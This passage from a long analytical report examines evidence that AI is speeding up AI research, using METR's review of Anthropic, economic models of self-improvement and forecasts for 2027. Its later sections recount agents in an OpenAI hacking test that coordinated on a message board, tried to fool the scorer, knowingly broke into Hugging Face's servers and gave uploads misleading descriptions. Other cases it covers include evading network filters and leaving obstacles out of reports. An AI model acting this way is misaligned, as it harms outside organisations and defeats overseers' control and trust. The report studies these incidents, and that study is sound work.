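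METR thinks the public version understated the acceleration. That view is understandable, because most readers wouldn't take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.97. But Anthropic thinks its estimate is probably too high, which gives it some reason to round down.

The August figure and METR's 1.9 are both close to 2, but they also measure slightly different things. Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared progress now with progress before October 2025. If progress is now 2 times as fast as before October 2025, and would have been 1.2 times as fast without the additional AI, then the additional AI contributed a factor of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The factor relative to having no AI would be somewhat higher, because AI was already helping a little in the earlier period.

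The exact speedup matters because Anthropic's safety policy counts a doubling as "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold, based on her reading of the assessment and the policy. METR's companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

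The measurements run from 1.3 to 3, so they can't distinguish 1.9 from 2.1. Whether Anthropic is judged to have crossed the threshold of 2 will therefore depend on who has the burden of proof. If stricter precautions begin only after a clear demonstration that it has, they will probably begin late.

The estimates in Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany its new models, also indicate that AI is speeding up AI development. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave an acceleration of at least 1.5, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. These estimates rely on much of the same internal data as METR's, so they aren't independent confirmation.

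Anthropic described another measure, the R&D Automation Index, in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. The index is the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. It rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. This is a serious weakness, because a model may overestimate how much a model contributed.

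Claude leading 26% of the work wouldn't by itself double the pace. If that work took no time and nothing else sped up, the formula above gives an overall speed-up of 1.35, which generously assumes that the index measures shares of working time. Most of a doubling would therefore have to come from AI helping with the other 74%, which fits what METR's interviewees said about assistance. In a post that Zvi quotes, Todd extrapolates the automation data and projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But people probably handed over the easiest work first, and six months of growth from almost nothing is weak evidence for when the hardest work will follow.

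### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where they depended on removed information. METR acknowledges that readers must therefore rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

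Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who is responsible for its safety policy, defended the redactions on the day the report came out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that details about what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He calls this a trade-off and thinks Anthropic chose correctly.

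The safety half of this argument is good. If a particular way of using agents doubles the pace of research, publishing it would let other companies copy it, and they might be less careful. But Anthropic would also want to hide the same details if it cared only about profit, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Outsiders can't tell which redactions are for safety and which are for profit.

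Anthropic could show the full report to a second group of evaluators, or to a government, without giving it to competitors. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

METR's other main reservation would remain even if every page were restored. Anthropic's index consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other work. No comparable index exists for how well they judge whether an experiment was worth running. But METR also notes that growth on Anthropic's index has sometimes understated growth in the models' real-world effects.

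McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks. The index scores and internal release dates of Models 2, 3 and 4 would help more than further estimates. Outsiders could then at least plot the trend themselves, and the scores alone would give competitors little idea of how to build the models.

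## Whether faster research feeds on itself

AI development feeds on itself only if each improvement brings the next one sooner. A year in which Anthropic's models improved at about 1.9 times the old rate is consistent with that, but also with a one-time speedup after which the pace holds steady or falls back.

Suppose AI tools make every researcher at a company twice as productive and then never get any better. Discoveries come faster at first. But the researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so each further discovery takes more work and the pace gradually falls back to what it was. The company stays ahead of where it would have been, but its lead stops growing. To keep up the faster pace, it needs tools that keep improving, and the research feeds on itself if it produces those improvements.

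### When a loop sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong such a loop has to be to produce self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster even if the company adds no people or chips. The paper mostly avoids the term "recursive self-improvement" because some writers use it for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for full automation. Its tentative answer is that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" but seems to be strengthening.

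In their model, *A* is algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the training compute, *A* doubles. The training time needed to match GPT-2's text prediction fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so by that measure *A* grew about 2.5-fold a year. *Ȧ* is the rate at which researchers add to *A*, and *C* is the capability of the models. An elasticity, written *ε*, is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

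*ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1*

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on the rate of new ones. The second is the feedback loop through which better algorithms make better AI models, which then find better algorithms. The threshold is 1 because, when *A* doubles, *Ȧ* must also double to keep the percentage growth rate the same.

Suppose *ε(Ȧ,A)* is 0.4 and the first doubling of *A* takes a year. Without help from AI, doubling *A* raises *Ȧ* only 1.32-fold (2^0.4), so the next doubling takes about a year and a half. Now suppose AI adds 0.3 to *ε* in one case and 0.9 in another, with people and chips fixed throughout.

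| Time taken, in months | No help from AI (total 0.4) | Weak loop (total 0.7) | Strong loop (total 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Third doubling | 28 | 18 | 8 |
| Fourth doubling | 42 | 22 | 6 |

The weak loop still helps, because four doublings take 67 months instead of 100. A company with a weak loop could truthfully report that AI was speeding up its research, even though each doubling took longer than the last. With the strong loop, doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 64 months. Infinite growth is impossible, so the elasticities must fall at some point, but a lot could happen before they do.

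The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. In this model, an explosion might not happen even if AI did all the research, because the gain in ability from each discovery might be too small to offset the added difficulty of the next.

### How close the loop is to the threshold

To put numbers in, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, experiments and AI researchers into one quantity, research effort or *R*. The condition then becomes a product:

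*[ε(Ȧ,R) ÷ (1 − ε(Ȧ,A))] × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1*

The part in square brackets is the return to research, which already allows for ideas getting harder to find. If progress has been steady, this return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes the return 1. They use 6.5 for *ε(C,A)*, from Epoch AI's data on compute and capability, so a tenfold increase in efficiency adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

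That leaves *ε(R,C)*, the gain in research effort from a better model, which has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional ECI point must therefore make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic about 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured whether faster research leads to still faster research. Cunningham and colleagues use Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, as their baseline because studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's staff later reported working four times as fast with Claude Mythos Preview, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

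This calculation is very uncertain. Staff probably overstated the fourfold gain, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, and making people faster doesn't speed up research proportionally if they have the same chips for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The table applies this formula, and also includes results for Redwood's guess that Mythos made staff only 1.55 times faster.

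| Assumptions | *ε(R,C)* | Threshold | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff 4 times faster, as in the paper | 0.087 | 0.15 | 1.8 times |
| The same, with compute for experiments fixed | 0.048 | 0.15 | 3.2 times |
| Staff 1.55 times faster | 0.027 | 0.15 | 5.6 times |
| The same, with compute for experiments fixed | 0.015 | 0.15 | 10 times |
| Staff 4 times faster, efficiency growing tenfold a year | 0.087 | 0.07 | Already past the threshold |

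Naam argued in September that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. The two rows based on Redwood's guess give figures in or very near that range, so his claim is reasonable for someone who thinks AI was giving researchers only modest help. The last row instead uses Anson Ho's estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, of how fast efficiency has grown across all of training. With that estimate, the loop would pass the threshold, but only if staff really were four times faster.

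These rows are also averages over more than a year, but the latest models matter most. By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting a 12-fold speed-up, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. If the models gained between 5 and 10 points in that time, each point made staff 7% to 15% faster. Those polls are weak evidence, but they suggest the feedback loop is getting stronger. In a July note for METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for its conclusion.

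### Compute for experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and most ideas fail. Epoch AI estimated that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other work that never reached a product. If AI made researchers ten times as productive and the chips stayed the same, Greenblatt's formula would give 3.5 times as much software progress.

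The formula may be too optimistic, because it assumes that more thinking can always substitute for some experiments, for instance by choosing them better. If research instead needs labour and experiments in roughly fixed proportions, extra researchers eventually add nothing without more experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to test which assumption is closer to the truth by looking at how companies responded to changing prices, but their results were inconclusive.

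Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong reason to buy more compute for them. Allowing for this, he calculates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, compared with METR's 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but that is a separate budget, so the two claims don't directly contradict each other. If Tadepalli is right, much of the acceleration depends on a supply of new chips.

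That supply could be part of a larger loop, in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this is obviously already happening at individual companies. But factories and data centres take years to build, and local opposition in the United States led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Compute could also limit the benefit of better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version in which capability equals training compute, *T*, multiplied by the smaller of *T* and the level of algorithmic progress, *A*. With *T* at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until training compute also increases. A less worrying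 possible explanation for the pattern is that developers looked for algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute every year.

### Work that stays human

If AI helps with some parts of research and not others, people become the scarce input, and *ε(Ȧ,C)* falls. People are most likely to remain necessary for judging what to try, where agents have been weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Choosing between options in a test is easier than thinking of them, but the result still suggests that research may not depend on human judgement for long.

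In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This limits how much AI can speed up its own development today, but it doesn't show where the limit will be next year. Even if people always had to do a tenth of the work, research could still speed up by up to tenfold.

### Waiting for training runs

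Some research has to happen in order. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5's training run took 90 to 165 days. If a company needs the results of one full run of that length before it can design the next, it gets between two and four generations a year, no matter how capable its agents are. A thousand agents can study the results in parallel, but only after the run finishes.

The equations of Cunningham and colleagues do not include such delays. Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, addresses them separately in a July report for Epoch AI, which *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites. He argues that limits on doing research in parallel could delay a technological singularity even after AI has taken over R&D.

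Waiting for training runs doesn't seem to limit progress much so far. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so its runs are either short or overlapping. Researchers can also learn a lot from small runs that take hours, and better algorithms train models to the same ability in less time.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that a system can't get good at solving problems without a source of problems, and that the only source is slow, expensive work in the real world. This is more convincing for running a hospital than for writing faster training code, where a computer can generate new problems and check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues account for this difference by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The feedback loop requires only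 the narrow ones, so AI could get rapidly better at mathematics and software while hospitals changed little.

### Ideas that get harder to find

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found *ε(Ȧ,A)* to be well below 1. This is the percentage change in the speed of technological progress (*Ȧ*) when the level of technology (*A*) rises by 1% and research effort stays fixed. Chips kept improving because the industry kept hiring more researchers. Studies of software and AI have likewise found that past discoveries alone don't sustain acceleration.

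Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive research labour must become to double the pace of AI progress. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. She assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, which means squaring that figure, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the doubled pace requires a still larger gain. She guesses that Anthropic now needs about a tenfold gain, close to the 12-fold speed-up its staff report. Both numbers are uncertain, and Cotra had not seen the unredacted METR report.

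Her argument weakens the case that faster research feeds on itself in one respect, because a tenfold gain produces only a doubling, and the gain has to keep growing to maintain that doubling. She still thinks rapid compounding is a reasonable default because the models are improving so quickly.

Some improvements also have a limit. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. AI is likely to help first with problems like this, where results are quick to check, so Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress exceeds the threshold for a while and then falls back below it unless AI has meanwhile learned to help with harder problems.

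### METR's search for bottlenecks

Unlike Cunningham and colleagues, METR could look for these limits in Anthropic's own data. METR, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would become a serious obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months. It concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

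This weakens the simplest reason for calm, that Anthropic was about to run out of something it needed. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and more might well change it again. METR itself says "we are not confident in our current assessment". Anthropic also redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't check it.

The finding is also narrower than the claim that the loop sustains itself. In the first table's weak loop, each doubling takes longer than the last even though nothing blocks progress. METR's published list also leaves out the work that people continue to do and the time that training runs take.

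### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply after METR's report. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates only slightly. It also adopted a new method, which subtracts 1 from the speed-up that engineers get from AI and extrapolates the doubling time of the remainder. An engineer who works twice as fast with AI today would work three times as fast after one doubling and five times as fast after two.

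On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define its arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

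The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Its authors say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but they doubt these would change the main conclusion. A larger weakness is that the forecast depends heavily on METR's subjective estimates. On those estimates, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, which the group calculates is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. If AI supplied only half of the increase, as in the upper end of Tadepalli's estimate, the factor would fall to 1.3.

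Others who took METR's report seriously changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. According to the same post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and is calling for a pause. Earlier, in August 2025, METR had asked forecasters how likely it was that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%.

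Naam's position and the AI Futures Project's are closer than they sound, because the loop could have been five times too weak in September and still be strengthening fast. A fivefold gap would close in about 14 months if *ε(R,C)* doubled every six months, but would never close if *ε(R,C)* stopped rising. Nobody has published a series of measurements that shows which is happening.

### Measurements that would separate them

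The most useful measurement would be how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pretraining has improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, so it also falls when a company trains a bigger model. Outsiders would also need the training compute to work out how much of the improvement came from better methods.

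They would also need to know how fast research effort is growing. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but no company has published what it spends on agents, experiments and people. If effort is now growing tenfold a year while efficiency still only triples each year, the return to research is about 0.5 and the threshold for *ε(R,C)* rises from 0.15 to 0.32. In that case, a burst of activity that looks like research feeding on itself could mean that companies are putting far more effort into each discovery.

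A company could estimate *ε(R,C)* itself by giving a new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the rest and comparing their results. METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 did this on a small scale for a single task. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier substitute: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, compute for experiments already limits progress more than the number of researchers does.

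## Agents acting beyond their authorisation: the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

The eighth step in the argument is that some AI systems act outside the limits their operators set. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI took more than a week to realise that its agents were responsible.

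Two long reports came out on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of these investigators work at METR and one at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's response was outside their remit, so the account of what its staff noticed comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

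### A hacking test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. Each task names a flaw in a program, which the agent must use to break in and retrieve a piece of data called the flag. Under the instructions, the agents could use only the named flaw, and any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. It also switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

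Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because it is often hard to tell whether a flaw is usable until somebody has used it. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the named flaws can't be used to reach the flag, and 198 of the 898 tasks have not been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough budget to run for days. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use with the normal safeguards.

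### From a request for help to an attack

On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message for other agents in an internal service they all used. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

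The investigators could read the models' written reasoning. When this section describes what an agent believed or wanted, it is reporting what the agent wrote in that reasoning.

Within hours, the agents had worked out what the flag for any task should be, without using the named flaw. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scoring program would check *how* they got the flag, so hundreds of them spent days trying to fool that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

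The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. The agents were looking for records there that would show how the scoring worked. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records. About 60 of them mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The investigators had no time to check the classification in detail. OpenAI's account puts more weight on the search for solutions, but in both accounts the agents wanted a passing score.

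On 11 July, agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access in several clusters of machines. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents were surprisingly well organised. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others specialised in particular parts of the attack. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, after other agents argued that the results would help hundreds. When impersonation became a concern, at least 19 agents started using cryptographic signatures. They also coordinated badly at times, as when one announced a plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. The investigators think the group reached some milestones that no single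 agent could have. By 13 July, however, it had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that some outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

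### Who noticed what, and when

| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another during training and reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw some of this around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service during ExploitGym | An alert led responders to the test and its message board. On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
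| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders discovered the takeover and rebuilt the service. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37 |
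| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly |

OpenAI linked its agents to the attack almost by accident. While cleaning up after the alert of 19 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack (Simon Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026).

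Nine days had passed since the agents first got data out of Hugging Face's servers. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue is more worrying than this delay, because responders had already correctly traced the alert to ExploitGym and found agents using a message board. When the service failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) as of security.

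OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, though OpenAI makes this claim already knowing what to look for. An earlier alert helps only if somebody acts on it. Under a new rule, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

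### Did the agents want anything beyond the task?

The agents had identified Hugging Face as off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

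A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, on the grounds that it would manipulate a real person, and the agent that had proposed it gave up the idea. But in about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

This is strong evidence that agents can coordinate an unauthorised attack on real systems, but much weaker evidence that they had aims of their own. Nearly all the deception that the investigators found was meant to fool the scorer or automated security checks. The agents rarely reasoned about how to hide from people, although some did give malicious uploads harmless-sounding descriptions. An agent with a secret plan to escape would presumably have taken more care to hide it from people. Adrien Carreira, who helped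 write Hugging Face's own account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reports.

Still, the goal of finishing their tasks doesn't explain everything the agents did. Agents gave up their own chance of success to help others, which may be a side effect of training them to collaborate. Of the 100 agents in the motive analysis, 66 also showed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, roughly as instrumental convergence predicts. Thorstad rejects the inference that agents will pursue power because it is useful to them, but in this attack hundreds of agents did pursue power, in the form of access to another company's machines. However, breaking into a company to pass a test is very far from disempowering humanity.

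The incident also provides little evidence about whether the agents would have resisted being stopped. The coordinators seem to have had no warning on 12 July. Agents that lost access to Hugging Face the next day mostly told the board or waited for the connection to return. According to The Decoder, METR thinks such an investigation should answer, among other things, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, but OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave that question out.

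Another reason for caution about the agents' motives is that the transcripts were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, do most of the reading. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. At least 96 transcripts also contained records that the agents had faked, apparently as small experiments. The size of the attack and the sequence of events are therefore more certain than the agents' reasons.

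### Unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs

The attack can't be used to estimate how often agents exceed their authorisation, because the investigators selected transcripts of agents that had used the message board. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a rate in tests where agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were disabled. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across several models. In 10 of them, or about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

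Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8% figure is therefore an average over models that may behave very differently. It is also imprecise because there were so few runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 4% to 14%.

The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. The attempts failed and AISI knows of no harm, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and Cyber Daily reports that it began investigating within an hour. AISI responded much faster than OpenAI, but the agents had already been active for up to three days.

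AISI had designed the test to bring out everything the models could do, so the rate for customers' agents should be lower. The legal news service Out-Law notes that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. Some of their actions may therefore have broken limits that seemed obvious to the testers but nobody had written down. The lack of explicit limits doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour, though. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes AISI's finding of "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", and AISI said the severity went beyond what it had anticipated.

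### Other cases in 2026

The table lists some of the year's other cases. The May case comes from OpenAI's technical report. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers the Anthropic case. The last two cases come from the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) and the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

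| Date | Developer | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | OpenAI | Agents in training used other people's Hugging Face accounts | OpenAI has no evidence of a link to the break-in that Hugging Face disclosed in July |
| From April | Anthropic | Three models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests | Malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed the cases on 30 July |
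| Summer | OpenAI | Agents probed US government websites | OpenAI disclosed this in September |
| 20 September | OpenAI | An agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot | OpenAI stopped the training run |

We can't infer from this list how often agents exceed their limits in ordinary use. Most of these agents were in training or testing, where safeguards are often weaker than in products. Developers also watch training and tests closely and have reasons to publish what they find, while customers may never notice when an agent misbehaves, or may keep quiet about it.

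### Careless tests or a tendency of the models

These incidents could mainly reflect badly designed tests, or a tendency that the models also show in other settings. Better sandboxes would fix the tests, but models with such a tendency could still act beyond their authorisation wherever a sandbox has a gap.

Several facts suggest that the tests contributed to the agents' behaviour. Impossible tasks did a lot to prompt it. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards and let agents share a service through which they could communicate, and its staff allowed the test to continue after an alert.

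OpenAI's experiments after the incident also suggest that the models' behaviour depended on their instructions. When OpenAI gave a model the harness and instructions that its customers' agents get, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell. The largest reduction was more than 100-fold. A separate system that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI checked. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments, but a reduction that large would be hard to explain if the instructions made no difference.

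Other facts point to the models as a cause. The behaviour began in ordinary office and research tasks, not in hacking tests. On 8 May, an agent was working on a spreadsheet that linked to files it couldn't open, and it tried to break into the shared service to reach them. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note asking others to upload it. In both cases the agent lacked something it needed, which must happen to customers' agents all the time.

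Training seems to have made the problem worse. OpenAI found that, over the training runs behind the research model, agents cheated more often and more often probed systems they had no legitimate reason to access. In one task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent took full control of its machine, changed the time, and received a reward, which taught the model that it could succeed by exceeding its limits.

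OpenAI's instructions ruled out every route except the named flaw, and many agents wrote that they were breaking the rules, so their knowledge is also hard to attribute to careless testing. Models from two companies behaved similarly in tests by three organisations. Agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work, which is a concern because developers are trying to build agents that work for weeks.

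The tests seem to have given the agents a motive and an opportunity, and training seems to explain why so many took it. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls the case "a major warning shot". A reader replied that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks. That could well be true, but it wouldn't make the attack any less harmful to Hugging Face.

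A low rate can also produce many incidents, because companies run agents in such large numbers. If customers' safeguards reduced AISI's 8% rate by a factor of 100, about 800 in every million runs would still involve unauthorised action. This estimate combines figures from two different tests, and most customers don't ask their agents to hack anything, so the real number could be far smaller.

### Stopping, and starting again

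Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could stop the agents. It blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. Staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

Broader pauses followed. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1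 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These pauses are good evidence that developers could still stop their systems in 2026 and would sometimes accept a commercial cost to do it. They are weaker evidence that developers could stop a system that tried to avoid being stopped. As far as anyone knows, none of these models tried to, and they ran mostly on computers that the developers controlled. The August pause did not prevent the incident of 20 September.

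OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved 6.1. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability as "critical". It is also the first publicly released model that OpenAI rates "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. In response, OpenAI increased monitoring and tightened its filters. But the new model is more prone to leaving known obstacles out of its reports, which could hide how it got past them.

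## From unauthorised action to lasting loss of control

In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI stopped the agents behind the break-in. The last step in the argument is about systems that people couldn't stop. Nobody has encountered such a system, so the evidence consists of tests of the skills it would need and incidents that ended within days. People disagree about how much either kind of evidence shows.

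### Degrees of lost control

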